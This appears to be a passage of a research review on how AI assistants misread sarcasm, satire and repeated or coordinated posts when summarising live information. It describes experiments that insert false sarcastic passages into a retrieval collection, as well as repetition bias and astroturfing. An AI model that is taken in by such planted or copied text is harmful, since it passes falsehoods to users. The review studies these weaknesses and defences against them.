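The highest scores come from *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026), which tested 59 inexpensive models in September 2025 on 1,000 posts about academic research, written by two stronger models. Haman used only posts that three strong models had independently given the same label, then checked all the labels. Half the posts were sarcastic ones that the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had misread. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash detected the sarcasm in all 500, while Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a home computer,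 detected it in 4%.

One sarcastic post praised a study's result as robust, as long as participant 12 stayed in the sample. Only 12 of the 59 models classified this as mockery rather than sincere praise. On the balanced half of the test, the models correctly identified 52% of the sarcastic posts on average, compared with at least 93% of every other kind.

Gemini 2.0 Flash was tested on both Haman's posts and the Reddit comments. It caught all 500 of Haman's difficult sarcastic posts but got only 37.5% of the Reddit triples right, or about 72% of single replies. Since the model was the same, the gap must come mostly from the posts and their labels. Haman's posts contain the evidence a reader needs, such as the remark about participant 12, and any post on which strong models disagreed was removed. Reddit comments depend on shared knowledge and are sometimes mislabeled. Live posts are probably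 more like the Reddit comments, so the near-perfect scores on Haman's posts are weak evidence of how an assistant would handle live posts.

All the models named here date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well be better at detecting sarcasm that is clear from the wording. That improvement wouldn't help with a post that has lost its context, like the bridge parody.

These tests also leave out most picture memes. Oprea and Magdy accepted only tweets that readers could judge without a picture. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* includes a task in which a model reads a written description of a cartoon and picks the funniest caption. GPT-4o again scored highest, at 23%, while guessing would give 10%. But this task doesn't test whether a model can tell if a picture shows a real event.

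### Why the share of jokes matters

A detector with known error rates can still be reliable on one topic and unreliable on another, because the chance that a flagged post is a joke depends on what share of all the posts are jokes. Suppose a detector catches 80% of jokes and wrongly flags 10% of sincere posts. The table shows how it would handle 10,000 posts on an ordinary subject, where 5% are jokes, and 10,000 on a subject that is trending because people are joking about it, where 60% are.

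| | 5% jokes | 60% jokes |
|---|---|---|
| Jokes it flags | 400 | 4,800 |
| Sincere posts it flags | 950 | 400 |
| Jokes it passes as sincere | 100 | 1,200 |
| Sincere posts it passes | 8,550 | 3,600 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30% | 92% |
| Share of passed posts that are jokes | 1% | 25% |

On the ordinary subject, about seven in ten of the posts the detector flags are sincere, because sincere posts far outnumber sarcastic ones. An assistant that discarded every flagged post would lose 950 sincere ones. That does little harm when thousands of other posts report the same thing, but one of the 950 could be the only eyewitness report of a fire.

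When most posts are jokes, the flags are reliable, but a quarter of the unflagged posts are also jokes. An assistant that wrote its answer from ten randomly chosen unflagged posts would have a 94% chance of using at least one joke, compared with 11% on the ordinary subject. Ranking posts by popularity could raise both figures.

Bayes' rule gives the same results more quickly. A flag multiplies the odds that a post is a joke by 8, which is 80% divided by 10%. A pass multiplies them by 2/9, which is 20% divided by 90%. If 5% of posts are jokes, the odds start at 1 to 19, and a flag raises them to 8 to 19, a probability of about 30%. If 60% are jokes, the odds start at 3 to 2, and a pass lowers them to 1 to 3, a probability of 25%.

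The readers in the iSarcasm study were less accurate than this imaginary detector. They caught 70% of the sarcastic tweets and wrongly flagged 13% of the others. With the same error rates on a stream where 2% of posts were sarcastic, roughly the share of unmarked sarcasm in SARC, fewer than one in ten of their flags would be right. Even if a detector caught 99% of the sarcasm in that stream and wrongly flagged only 1% of the other posts, a third of its flags would be wrong.

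Khodak and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice. A simple program that counted words picked the sarcastic reply out of a pair from Reddit's politics forum 76% of the time. When it had to find sarcastic replies among a larger number of sincere ones, its F1 score was only 27 out of 100. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the program's high accuracy on the balanced test didn't carry over to the harder task.

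An assistant usually doesn't know in advance what share of the posts are jokes, but it can estimate the share from the number of posts the detector flags. In the example, the detector flags 13.5% of the posts on the ordinary subject and 52% on the trending one. Subtracting the 10% it would flag if every post were sincere, then dividing by 70%, the difference between the rates at which it flags jokes and sincere posts, gives joke shares of 5% and 60%. This calculation assumes that the detector's error rates are the same for every subject, which is unlikely when a joke is new.

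Each post in the table is a separate test of the detector, but a detector that misreads a copied joke will usually misread every copy. With the Klay Thompson story, a detector would probably have caught nearly all the copies or missed nearly all of them. Accuracy measured on thousands of different posts is therefore a poor guide to the chance that a detector will miss nearly every copy of one joke.

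### Explaining a joke and still believing it

Satire tests show that a model can understand a joke and still accept something false from it. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026) describes a test on Australian and American satirical news. A language model scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on how well it explained the satire and, separately, on whether it identified what the article was mocking. One explanation scored 4 for the satire but 1 for the target. The model that wrote it had accepted the article's premise that Canada was an underdog nation, and it described a real athlete and a real event as if the article were reporting on them seriously. Roughly half of the target scores followed this pattern.

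If models in live assistants behave in the same way, asking a model whether an article is satire will not be enough, because it could answer yes and still repeat an invented detail from the article as background. In the New York case, an assistant might recognise the joke about police shooting an earthquake and still report that the mayor had sent extra officers into the subway.

Models can also absorb satire during training and repeat it later without searching. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models with serious questions based on articles from satirical sites, including The Onion and its French and Spanish counterparts, and on ironic or misleading forum posts. The models were not given the articles. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won the elections. The paper's example of a bad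 answer names Italy, describes a secret agreement between the French president and the Italian prime minister, and cites Le Monde, a serious newspaper. The citation gives the joke a respectable source, as the geology company did when it republished The Onion.

When Le Jeune and colleagues also told the models to answer briefly, 11 of the 17 became significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. They suggest that a short answer leaves no room for the explanation needed to reject a false premise. Trending summaries are short too and may have the same problem, though the experiment did not include them.

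### Answering from sarcastic passages

Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of how well models read sarcastic sources, in *Emotional RAG LLMs*. They used a search program to find Wikipedia passages for each question in Natural Questions, a public set of factual questions. They then assigned each passage at random to one of five language models, with instructions to rewrite it with subtle sarcasm.

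Some of the sarcastic passages kept the original facts. For others, a model first changed the facts, including the answer to the question if the passage contained it, and then a model made the altered passage sarcastic. The researchers built four test sets from this material, and in each one the model received ten passages with every question:

- **Plain:** the original Wikipedia passages.
- **True sarcasm:** every passage is sarcastic, and all of them keep the original facts.
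- **Placed false sarcasm:** a false sarcastic passage stands directly before each of the first two passages that contain the right answer, and some of the irrelevant passages are sarcastic but true.
- **Searched false sarcasm:** the false sarcastic passages go into the collection that the search program looks through, and its ranking decides which ones the model receives.

The false passages differ from ordinary sarcasm because the meaning behind the sarcasm is the altered fact. The rewriting instructions told the model to keep the underlying meaning and change only the phrasing, so a reader who understood the sarcasm perfectly would still get the wrong answer. To get the right one, the answering model has to distrust the sarcastic passage because of its tone and believe another passage instead. That rule of thumb worked in the two sets with false sarcasm, where sarcastic passages were often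 false, but it would be a bad rule for sarcastic complaints about a bridge that really is closed.

#### What the search programs found

Reichman and colleagues added about a million sarcastic passages to the collection, making up 4.5% of the total. Three search programs ranked a sarcastic passage first for 9.7% to 16.2% of the questions, which is 2.2 to 3.6 times the sarcastic passages' share of the collection. Sarcastic passages made up 19% to 31% of the top 20 results. One program ranked a correct passage first for 36.1% of the questions before the sarcastic passages were added and for 32.1% afterward.

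The sarcastic passages may have appeared often in the results because of their subject, not their sarcasm. The researchers made them from passages that a search program had already retrieved for these questions, whereas most of the collection was about something else. The experiment did not include plain copies of the same passages, which might have appeared just as often, so it cannot show whether search programs prefer sarcasm. Still, sarcasm did not keep these passages out of the results, and a joke on the subject of a question can rank highly because of its subject alone, as the glue comment apparently did.

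#### What false sarcasm did to the answers

The table gives the percentage of questions that four models answered correctly, with and without the remedies that the researchers tried.

| Model and remedy | Plain | True sarcasm | Placed false sarcasm | Searched false sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, no remedy | 45.6 | 45.4 | 41.4 | 41.6 |
| With prompt and tags | 49.0 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 47.4 |
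| With neutral rewriting as well | 48.1 | 50.7 | 45.1 | 45.8 |
| Llama2-70B, no remedy | 50.9 | 48.9 | 45.0 | 46.2 |
| With prompt and tags | 47.6 | 46.4 | 42.7 | 44.2 |
| With neutral rewriting as well | 50.7 | 52.3 | 47.2 | 48.1 |
| Mistral-8B, no remedy | 46.3 | 46.3 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| With prompt and tags | 46.7 | 46.5 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| With neutral rewriting as well | 45.4 | 45.6 | 40.4 | 41.5 |
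| Mistral-Large, no remedy | 46.4 | 47.0 | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| With prompt and tags | 47.0 | 46.7 | 44.4 | 45.3 |
| With neutral rewriting as well | 46.6 | 45.9 | 43.4 | 44.7 |

Without any remedy, sarcastic passages with true facts made little difference. Llama2-70B lost 2 points and the others changed by less than 1, even though all ten passages were sarcastic. Sarcastic passages with false facts lowered the models' scores by 2 to 6 points. It is unclear whether the sarcasm caused that loss, because none of the four sets contains the same false facts in a plain tone. Plain false passages might have lowered scores as much or more, since their tone would give the model no sign that they were false.

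The order of the passages affected accuracy. In a separate run, Llama2-7B was 41.4% accurate when the false passage came before the correct one and 45.5% accurate when it came after. The second figure is almost the same as with no false passages. An assistant that ranks a popular joke above a correction would put them in the more harmful order.

#### A prompt, tags and neutral rewriting

The simplest remedy was a prompt that told the model to consider each passage's intent and tone as well as its literal content. The researchers also added intent tags, which are labels in the model's input that mark each passage as sarcastic or not. They trained a small classifier on SARC to write the tags, and it was right about 97% of the time on the rewritten passages. The table shows results with perfect tags, but using the classifier's tags instead changed no score by more than 0.2 points.

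Such high accuracy from a classifier trained on Reddit comments suggests that the artificial sarcasm was easy to spot. People had trouble with real sarcasm in the same collection, while models also did well on the invented posts in Haman's test. Sarcasm tags on live posts would contain many more errors.

In the results table from Reichman and colleagues, the prompt raised Llama2-7B's scores by 1.5 to 6.8 points but lowered Llama2-70B's by 2.0 to 3.3 points on every set. For the Mistral models, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 1.2. Reichman and colleagues nevertheless write that the prompt improved both Llama models and that Llama2-70B gained 3.9%. That figure matches Llama2-70B's average relative gain when the passages were also rewritten in a neutral tone, so it may have come from the wrong rows of the table.

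They suggest that the prompt makes models more sceptical, which helps when sarcastic text contains false facts and hurts slightly when it doesn't. That might explain why Llama2-7B gained more on the sets with false sarcasm than on the set with true sarcasm. It doesn't explain why Llama2-70B also got worse on the sets where scepticism should have helped.

It is also unclear whether the prompt works by helping models read sarcasm. On Llama2-7B, the prompt without tags raised accuracy on the plain Wikipedia passages from 45.6% to 49.2%, although they contained no sarcasm. Some of its benefit must therefore come from something else, perhaps the instruction to read carefully. Tags without the prompt did not help on the plain or true sarcastic passages but added about 2 points on the two sets with false passages. With the prompt, adding tags changed each result by less than half a point.

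The third remedy was to remove the sarcasm from the passages. A version of Llama 3.1, trained for this purpose, rewrote them in a neutral tone, and the answering model received the rewritten passages along with the prompt. Compared with the prompt and tags, this raised accuracy on true sarcasm by 3.8 points for Llama2-7B and 5.9 for Llama2-70B, but lowered it by almost a point for both Mistral models. On the two sets with false passages, average accuracy across the four models hardly changed, because a large gain for Llama2-70B offset losses for the other three.

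*Reading with Intent* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) reports much the same pattern with two Qwen2 models in place of the Mistral ones. Rewriting raised average accuracy on true sarcasm by 2.8 points and changed the averages on false sarcasm by less than half a point. Most of the gain again came from the two Llama models, whose results appear in both papers. The larger Qwen2 model gained only 0.2 points.

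It makes sense that rewriting would not help with false passages, because a neutral version of a false statement is still false and no longer has the tone that might have made a model suspicious. In one of the researchers' examples, a Reddit user wrote with mock outrage that a Best Buy computer was "only $1999.99", and the rewriting model turned this into a plain statement of the price, which lost the user's point about it. A neutral rewriting of the Klay Thompson copypasta would have looked much like the summary that Grok published.

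Even the gains on true sarcasm may have another cause. Both Llama models scored higher on the rewritten sarcastic passages than on the original Wikipedia passages under any condition in the table. If rewriting had only removed the sarcasm, the scores should have been about the same. The rewriting model may also have simplified the text or moved the answer to a more prominent place.

These experiments are weak evidence about current assistants. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and models have changed greatly since then. The sarcasm was artificial, and the passages were much longer and more factual than most posts. Human raters gave the rewritten passages an average of 3.4 out of 5 for realism, but that figure covers all eleven tones the researchers produced, including anger and envy. The second paper comes from the same laboratory and uses the same test sets, so it is not an independent replication.

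The questions were also easier in one respect than those people ask about live events. The results usually included Wikipedia passages with the right answer, and a model could sometimes have answered from its training. When someone asks whether a bridge closed ten minutes ago, a model can't answer from its training, and the only posts about the bridge may be jokes.

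## Repetition, popularity and independent corroboration

An assistant could understand every post it retrieves and still misjudge what the posts prove together. Trending summaries rely on an argument that people rarely spell out:

1. Many posts make the same claim.
2. Each post is some evidence for the claim.
3. So the claim is probably true.

The conclusion also requires the posts to be independent of one another. If they are not, many posts may be no stronger evidence than one.

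### Ten posts or one post ten times

Suppose a claim has a 1% chance of being true before anyone posts about it, and a post making the claim is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each independent post doubles the odds, which start at 1 to 99. Ten independent posts raise them to 1,024 to 99, a probability of about 91%. But if nine of the ten are copies of the first, and people would have copied it whether or not it was true, only the first post changes the odds, to 2 to 99, a probability of about 2%.

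| What the ten posts are | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent posts | 1,024 to 99 | 91% |
| Three independent posts and seven copies | 8 to 99 | 7% |
| One post and nine copies | 2 to 99 | 2% |
| One joke, equally likely either way, and nine copies | 1 to 99 | 1% |

The last row is closest to the Klay Thompson story. The second premise is also false in that story, because the joke was about missed shots and so was no evidence of vandalism. A thousand copies of it would have left the odds at 1 to 99.

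*Independent corroboration* is agreement between sources that did not get the claim from one another or from a common origin. Ten witnesses who post because of the same fire can still be independent in this sense, since that connection exists only if there is a fire. Sources are not independent when their connection would exist even if the claim were false, as when ten people read the same post. Whether fans, editors or a paid campaign produced the copies does not change how much evidence they add.

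Reposts can still be weak evidence. If each of the nine reposts was 10% more likely to appear if the claim was true than if it was false, together they would raise the probability from 2% to about 4.5%. If people prefer to repost shocking claims, and shocking claims are more often false, the reposts would lower the probability.

Many posts fall somewhere between a copy and an independent report. Ten people might look at one photograph of a fire and describe it in their own words. Each may notice something the others missed, but if the photograph is from another year, all ten are wrong together. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives a formula for reports that are numerical estimates with normally distributed errors. If the errors of any two reports have a correlation of *ρ*, then *m* reports are worth

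*m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten reports are worth about 1.8 independent reports, and no number of them can be worth more than 2.

Bara also tested what happens when a system ignores such a connection. A small language model read memos about the revenue of fictional companies, and a simple statistical method combined its estimates as if they were independent. The method produced a range that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. The range contained it 94% of the time with one reading of one memo, but only 26% of the time with 32 readings of the same memo. The extra readings made the range narrower without making it more accurate. When 16 readings came from 16 different memos, the range contained the true figure 93% of the time.

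### Why the text may not reveal a common origin

Bara proves that an assistant that receives ten matching posts cannot always tell from the posts alone which row of the table applies. Suppose a claim has even odds and two reports support it, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. If one report is a copy of the other, the claim is 70% likely to be true. If the two are independent, it is 84.5% likely. The reports look the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only the reports must give the same probability in both, and it will be off by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

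Identical wording can still be evidence of copying, and a long identical passage is much better evidence than a short one. Two strangers could easily both write "the bridge is closed" without copying, but hundreds could not each have composed the same paragraph about Klay Thompson's bricks.

Copying is hard to detect once the text has been reworded. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested a program that looks for shared runs of five words. It matched 92% of lightly edited news articles to their originals, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had rewritten while keeping all the facts. It also missed rewrites by two other models.

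Established news outlets copy too. The same program linked 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 to a near-copy at another outlet. In a sample of 150 linked pairs, 123 shared an origin, most often a news agency, a common owner or a syndication deal. The other 27 matched only because they contained the same standard text, such as login pages. An assistant that finds a story in two newspapers may therefore have found only one source. Journalists' two-source rule allows for this by counting independent sources instead of publications.

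### What upvotes, followers and trending rank measure

Ranking systems widely use popularity figures, which are easier to obtain than the origin of a claim. But these figures measure reactions and attention, which are only loosely connected to whether the claim is true.

| Signal | What it counts | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Upvotes or likes | People who saw a post and chose to react | Whether they checked it or simply enjoyed it |
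| Follower count | Accounts that follow the author | Why they follow, or what the author knows about this subject |
| Trending rank | A recent rise in posts about a subject | Whether the posts agree, are serious or share an origin |

Votes also influence one another. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan note in *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) that experiments have found that earlier ratings change later ones, and that people pay more attention to whatever is at the top. An early upvote can move a comment up the page, where more people see it and vote for it. A comment's upvotes are therefore not independent judgements, even if every voter is sincere.

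An upvote is evidence for a claim only if voters are more likely to upvote true claims than false ones. That may be so in a forum where plumbers vote on advice about a leaking pipe, since many of them know the answer. It is unlikely for a post parodying a transport department, which people upvote because it is funny.

### Which sources models favour by default

Language models also treat some sources as more credible than others, even when nobody has told them to. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) measured this in 13 open-weight (downloadable) models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families.

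The study took 373 invented people, buildings, events and other entities and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth, to an equally plausible value. This produced 7,440 conflict pairs, each made up of two tables that differ in one detail. A model received both tables with a question about that detail and had to choose answer A or answer B. Because the entities were fictional, it could not have learned the answer in training. Each pair appeared in both orders because models often choose whichever option comes first.

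The sources were invented as well. Some were newspapers with names like "The [Town] Herald", some were government offices such as a town's civil registry, some were people with common American names, and some were social media users with handles like @GrantedMortal7505. Schuster and colleagues asked each question with and without these names and compared the probability that the model gave to answer A:

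source preference = probability of A with sources named − probability of A without sources

If a model gave answer A a probability of 50% without sources, and 62% when A came from a government office and answer B from a social media user, its preference for the government office would be 12 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any bias toward answer A itself. The researchers then averaged this preference over all the conflict pairs.

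All 13 models favoured a claim with a named source over one marked "No source available". Overall, they ranked government first, then newspapers, then individual people and social media users. Eleven models ranked both government and newspapers above both individual people and social media users. Models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. An author's age, gender or academic title had little effect.

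A further test added the option "Can't be answered". Most models rarely chose it, although the tables gave no basis for an answer except the names of the sources. An assistant with the same tendency would pick a side when it should report that its sources disagree.

This ranking is often sensible, since a city's transport department usually knows whether its bridge is open. But the government offices in the experiment did not exist, so the models can only have responded to the form of their names. A parody of a transport department has the same form of name, which may give it credibility if the parody label doesn't reach the model.

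A model's preference for certain news outlets can outweigh the content of an article. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of 12 models. Some of the tests used news about 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that shows left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage side by side. A model received one article of each kind and picked one. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but left the articles unchanged, the choices shifted noticeably towards articles now labelled with the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. The smaller models had weaker preferences. Telling models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

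Khan and colleagues also found that models recognise an outlet's social media handle mainly when it resembles the outlet's name. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name but in only 53% under its real handle, @apfactcheck. A model might therefore choose an impostor over the real account if the impostor's handle is closer to the outlet's name. Follower counts had inconsistent effects in these tests, and some models favoured accounts with fewer followers. This differs from Schuster and colleagues' findings, so it is unclear how a given assistant would treat a large following.

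More recent models have similar preferences when they run their own searches. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models, several of them from 2026, requests for products, hotels and academic papers. They examined pairs of results in which one met one more of the user's requirements than the other and the model selected only one. The models chose the worse result a median of 68% of the time when it came from a website they favoured and the better one came from a website they avoided, compared with 2% when the websites were reversed. Hiding the websites' names weakened the effect. None of the requests concerned news, but the results show that the preference also appears outside artificial tables.

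### When repetition outweighs the source

Schuster and colleagues next paired the sources at opposite ends of their ranking. A government office gave one answer and social media gave a different one, which had one of three forms of extra support. The table shows how much each form changed the models' source preference on average.

| How the social media answer appeared | Average shift, in percentage points | Source the models then favoured |
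|---|---|---|
| In two identical tables, from two users | 33.9 | Social media |
| In one table that named two users | 6.2 | Government |
| In two identical tables, from the same user | 30.0 | Social media |

Naming a second user in the same table changed the preference by only 6 points, while adding a second copy of the table from the same user changed it by 30. The models were responding mostly to the amount of repeated text. This is *repetition bias*, a model's tendency to favour a claim because it appears several times in its input, even from one source. It appeared in all 13 models, and it persisted when the repeated table had no named source.

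A model that counts one user's repeated post as corroboration is plainly making a mistake. The right way to treat identical tables from two users is less clear, because they might be independent reports or a post and its copy, and the experiment gave no way to tell.

Other experiments suggest that the bias varies widely between models. Metales and colleagues gave four models false claims about invented people, with reports from invented news outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the percentage of 80 claims each model accepted.

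| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 74 | 34 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 82 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 100 |

The meaningful result is the change from one column to the next. Accepting a false claim was not in itself a sign of poor judgement, because the models had only the reports to go on and accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. Copies had a large effect on the two small models, which also ignored the note about their common source. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note, and its acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76% with copies, a change too small to rule out chance. But it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings, and still accepted 36% when a note explained that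 these were rewrites of one story.

More copies did not always have more effect. With ten copies instead of three, acceptance fell to 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) found that repetition in a simulated news feed made Gemma 3 4B rate claims as more true but made GPT-5 nano mildly sceptical of repeated posts. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found that a series of messages has less effect than the individual messages' effects added together. An assistant's repetition bias therefore has to be measured on the model it uses.

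The strongest current models can weigh dependent reports correctly when told exactly how the reports are connected. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were and gave figures for how far reports from the same source shared errors. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability in nearly every case. When the prompt described the connection only in words, Claude came that close in 319 of 998 cases and GPT in 435. Some of this drop was unavoidable because the words contained less information than the figures.

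Two cheaper models, which ran without step-by-step reasoning, did worse even when given the exact figures. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three reports that repeated one source almost as heavily as three separate reports. GPT-6 Luna made the opposite error and stayed too close to the starting probability. A company that uses a cheaper model to summarise thousands of posts could run into either error.

Live posts are not labelled with how they are connected, and a model that works out the connection may not use it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) showed this with medical research, where one clinical trial often leads to several papers. In each of three test cases, GPT-5.5 correctly identified which of two new papers came from a separate trial all ten times it was asked. When it weighed the evidence in a separate conversation, it counted a second paper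 from the same trial as independent corroboration five times out of five. This happened in all three cases, though three is a small number. An assistant might likewise recognise a repost when asked about it and still count it as a separate source.

### What prompting and retraining can change

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to take repetition into account. Schuster and colleagues added an instruction to identify and assess the sources behind each answer, which ended with "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." The instruction reduced the bias but in most cases did not restore the models' original ranking of sources.

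More specific instructions have worked better in some settings. Krishna and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to group papers by trial, and labelled each paper with its trial's number. In each of two further test cases, the model's false counts of independent corroboration fell from four out of five to none. This remedy depends on the labels, and rumours have no equivalent of a clinical trial's registration number.

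An instruction to discount repetition can also make a model ignore real evidence. Shao and colleagues told models to count only the earliest report from each source. When the three reports from a source contained separate evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction, and their typical error rose from almost zero to about 21 percentage points. The same instruction helped Claude Haiku 5.5 when the reports only repeated each other. Whether the instruction is worth using depends on both the model and the posts.

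Schuster and colleagues also retrained a small model, Gemma 3 4B. They kept an unchanged copy as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, on 1,500 conflict pairs. They gave the student each pair in two versions, one plain and one with one of the tables repeated. Training pushed the student's answers to both versions towards the teacher's answers to the plain one, with 80% of the weight on the repeated version and 20% on the plain one. A final training stage used only the plain versions, to preserve the teacher's ranking of sources.

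They tested the student, with a prompt about credibility, on new entities and on kinds of source absent from its training. When a government office opposed an unsourced claim, the shift caused by repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, a reduction of 79%. The student's preference for the government office was 21.5 points, about 72.5% of the teacher's 29.6. When the government office opposed social media, the shift fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for the government office rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

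This is a large improvement, and it carried over to kinds of source the student had not trained on. But the researchers retrained only one small model, and all their tests used tidy tables with two equally plausible answers. They point out that deleting duplicate tables would have worked in their setting, though not in a realistic one. The method also targets the teacher's ranking, so it makes a model's preferences consistent but not better founded. Because every repeated table was identical, the tests don't show whether the student would still give proper weight to two witnesses who describe the same event in different words. Other systems try to reweigh sources from outside the model.

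### How Reddit Answers chooses comments

Goyal and colleagues audited Reddit Answers to examine how a live product weighs ordinary users. They turned real posts from 20 advice forums, on subjects such as money, health and relationships, into 10,000 short questions. They asked the tool each question three times, which gave 30,000 answers, and collected the full threads behind those answers, which contained 14.68 million comments. They could then compare the comments the tool used with others in the same thread that it didn't use.

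The tool mostly selected comments that were already popular. The median comment it used had a higher score than 91% of the comments in its thread, compared with 45% for the median comment it left out. A comment one standard deviation higher in the thread's ranking had 2.88 times the odds of selection, after allowing for its length, age and position. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of the collection but only 0.53% of those used.

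Early comments had an advantage too. The median comment used in an answer appeared 1.2 hours after the original post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest. A correction posted the day after a popular mistake is therefore at a disadvantage in both timing and votes. The tool also almost never used comments that moderators had pinned or marked as official. Leaving these out usually makes sense because many only repeat a forum's rules, but a moderator's pinned warning about a hoax could also be left out.

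These figures do not prove that the tool uses scores directly. Popular comments may answer the question better, and the researchers could not fully measure relevance. The pattern held when they compared only direct replies to the original post, and a statistical check suggested that a hidden difference in relevance was unlikely to explain it. They did not measure whether the chosen comments were true, and they tested only requests for advice, for which votes may be a better guide than for breaking news.

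When a question was asked twice, both runs used exactly the same threads 41.8% of the time for questions from the larger forums and 24.6% of the time for those from the smaller forums. When the threads were the same, the wording of the answer usually was too. A person who asks twice and gets the same answer may therefore be getting it from the same comments, in which case the second answer doesn't independently corroborate the first.

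Other assistants answer from quite different sources. When the researchers required GPT-5 to search the web for 1,000 of the same questions, only 7 of its 2,065 citations were to Reddit, and many were to official and medical websites. A person with a health question would get popular comments from one tool and institutional advice from the other, mainly because the two tools search different sources.

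### Does distrusting ordinary users silence eyewitnesses?

The first person to see a fire may have forty followers and no upvotes, and no official account will have confirmed the fire yet. A model that gives more weight to institutions and a ranking system that gives more weight to popular posts will both miss that person's post. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge the wider problem that people on the margins of society can be more credible than institutions and still go unheard.

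The audit of Reddit Answers found that the tool was less likely to choose comments that described personal experience, even after the researchers allowed for the comments' scores. The tool also rewrote the comments it chose, and words such as "I" and "my" fell from 3.3% of the words in the quoted comments to 0.06% of those in the answers. The "I" in "I saw smoke from my window" is some evidence that the author did not get the claim from somebody else, and shortening the post to "there is smoke" removes that evidence.

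But an assistant can be cautious about each ordinary user and still learn a lot from several of them. In the example at the start, each post was weak evidence, but ten independent posts raised the probability of an unlikely claim to 91%. If an official statement multiplies the odds by 50, six independent witnesses who each double the odds outweigh it, because together they multiply the odds by 64. An assistant that looks for independence will also favour witnesses over celebrities, because a second witness with ten followers adds evidence, while an account with a million followers that repeats the first witness adds almost none.

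An assistant can undercount witnesses if it treats similar wording as a sign of copying. Witnesses in a hurry write short, similar posts, so the assistant may count six people who wrote "fire at the arena" as one. Details that a copier would be unlikely to invent, such as photographs from different angles, are a more reliable sign that the witnesses are separate people.

The objection is strongest when there is only one witness. The absence of other posts matters more when many people could have seen the event. A missile strike on a city would produce thousands of posts within minutes, so a report of one from a single source is suspicious. A fire on an empty road at night might have only one witness, so the absence of other posts would mean little. In that case the assistant can report that one person says there is a fire and that nobody else has confirmed it. This wording avoids stating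 the fire as fact, but still gives drivers a warning they would otherwise miss if it is real.

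## Coordinated posting and how it differs from a crowd

*Coordinated posting* is posting by several accounts under a common plan. The plan may be an agreement among the people posting, an instruction from an employer, or one person's decision to use many accounts. It may be visible to anyone who visits the forum where it began, or hidden so that the posts look like independent opinions. A crowd can produce a similar burst of posts without a plan, because many people have seen the same thing or because strangers spontaneously copy a joke they like, which is called a *pile-on*.

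| What produces the posts | Common plan? | Hidden? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real agreement | No | – | Commuters who each find the bridge closed |
| Pile-on | No | – | Fans who copied the joke about Klay Thompson's bricks |
| Open prank | Yes | No | Gamers who praised a feature that did not exist |
| Hidden marketing | Yes | Yes | Sellers who pose as satisfied customers |
| Manufactured trend | Yes | Yes | Accounts under one controller that push a slogan |
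| State campaign | Yes | Usually | A government's allies who run seemingly unrelated news sites |

Coordinated posts can be true. If tenants agree to complain about a broken lift at nine o'clock on Monday, each is still an independent witness, because each has climbed the stairs. Hiding the coordination does harm because readers can't allow for it. If a restaurant's staff secretly wrote its ten best reviews, readers will count ten happy diners when they could have ignored the reviews had they known.

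### Why the brick joke looks like a campaign

The posts about Thompson's bricks have most of the usual signs of a campaign. In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019) studied *astroturfing*, in which organisers fake a grassroots movement. They name three features that all such attacks share: many posts, a short period of posting, and content that is pre-written or computer-generated. The fans' posts fit well, since many accounts pasted the same ready-made story soon after one game.

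The fans apparently had no organiser, but the text of a post can't show that. The way the posts spread is a better clue. A joke passes from one person to the next, so copies build up as more people see it, while a controller can make hundreds of accounts post in the same minute. Even this clue can mislead, because thousands of people also post at once when a game ends.

The accounts' history may also help distinguish coordinated posting from a crowd. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) describes attackers who used the same set of accounts for one fake trend after another. Fans also post together game after game, but their accounts usually contain years of other conversation.

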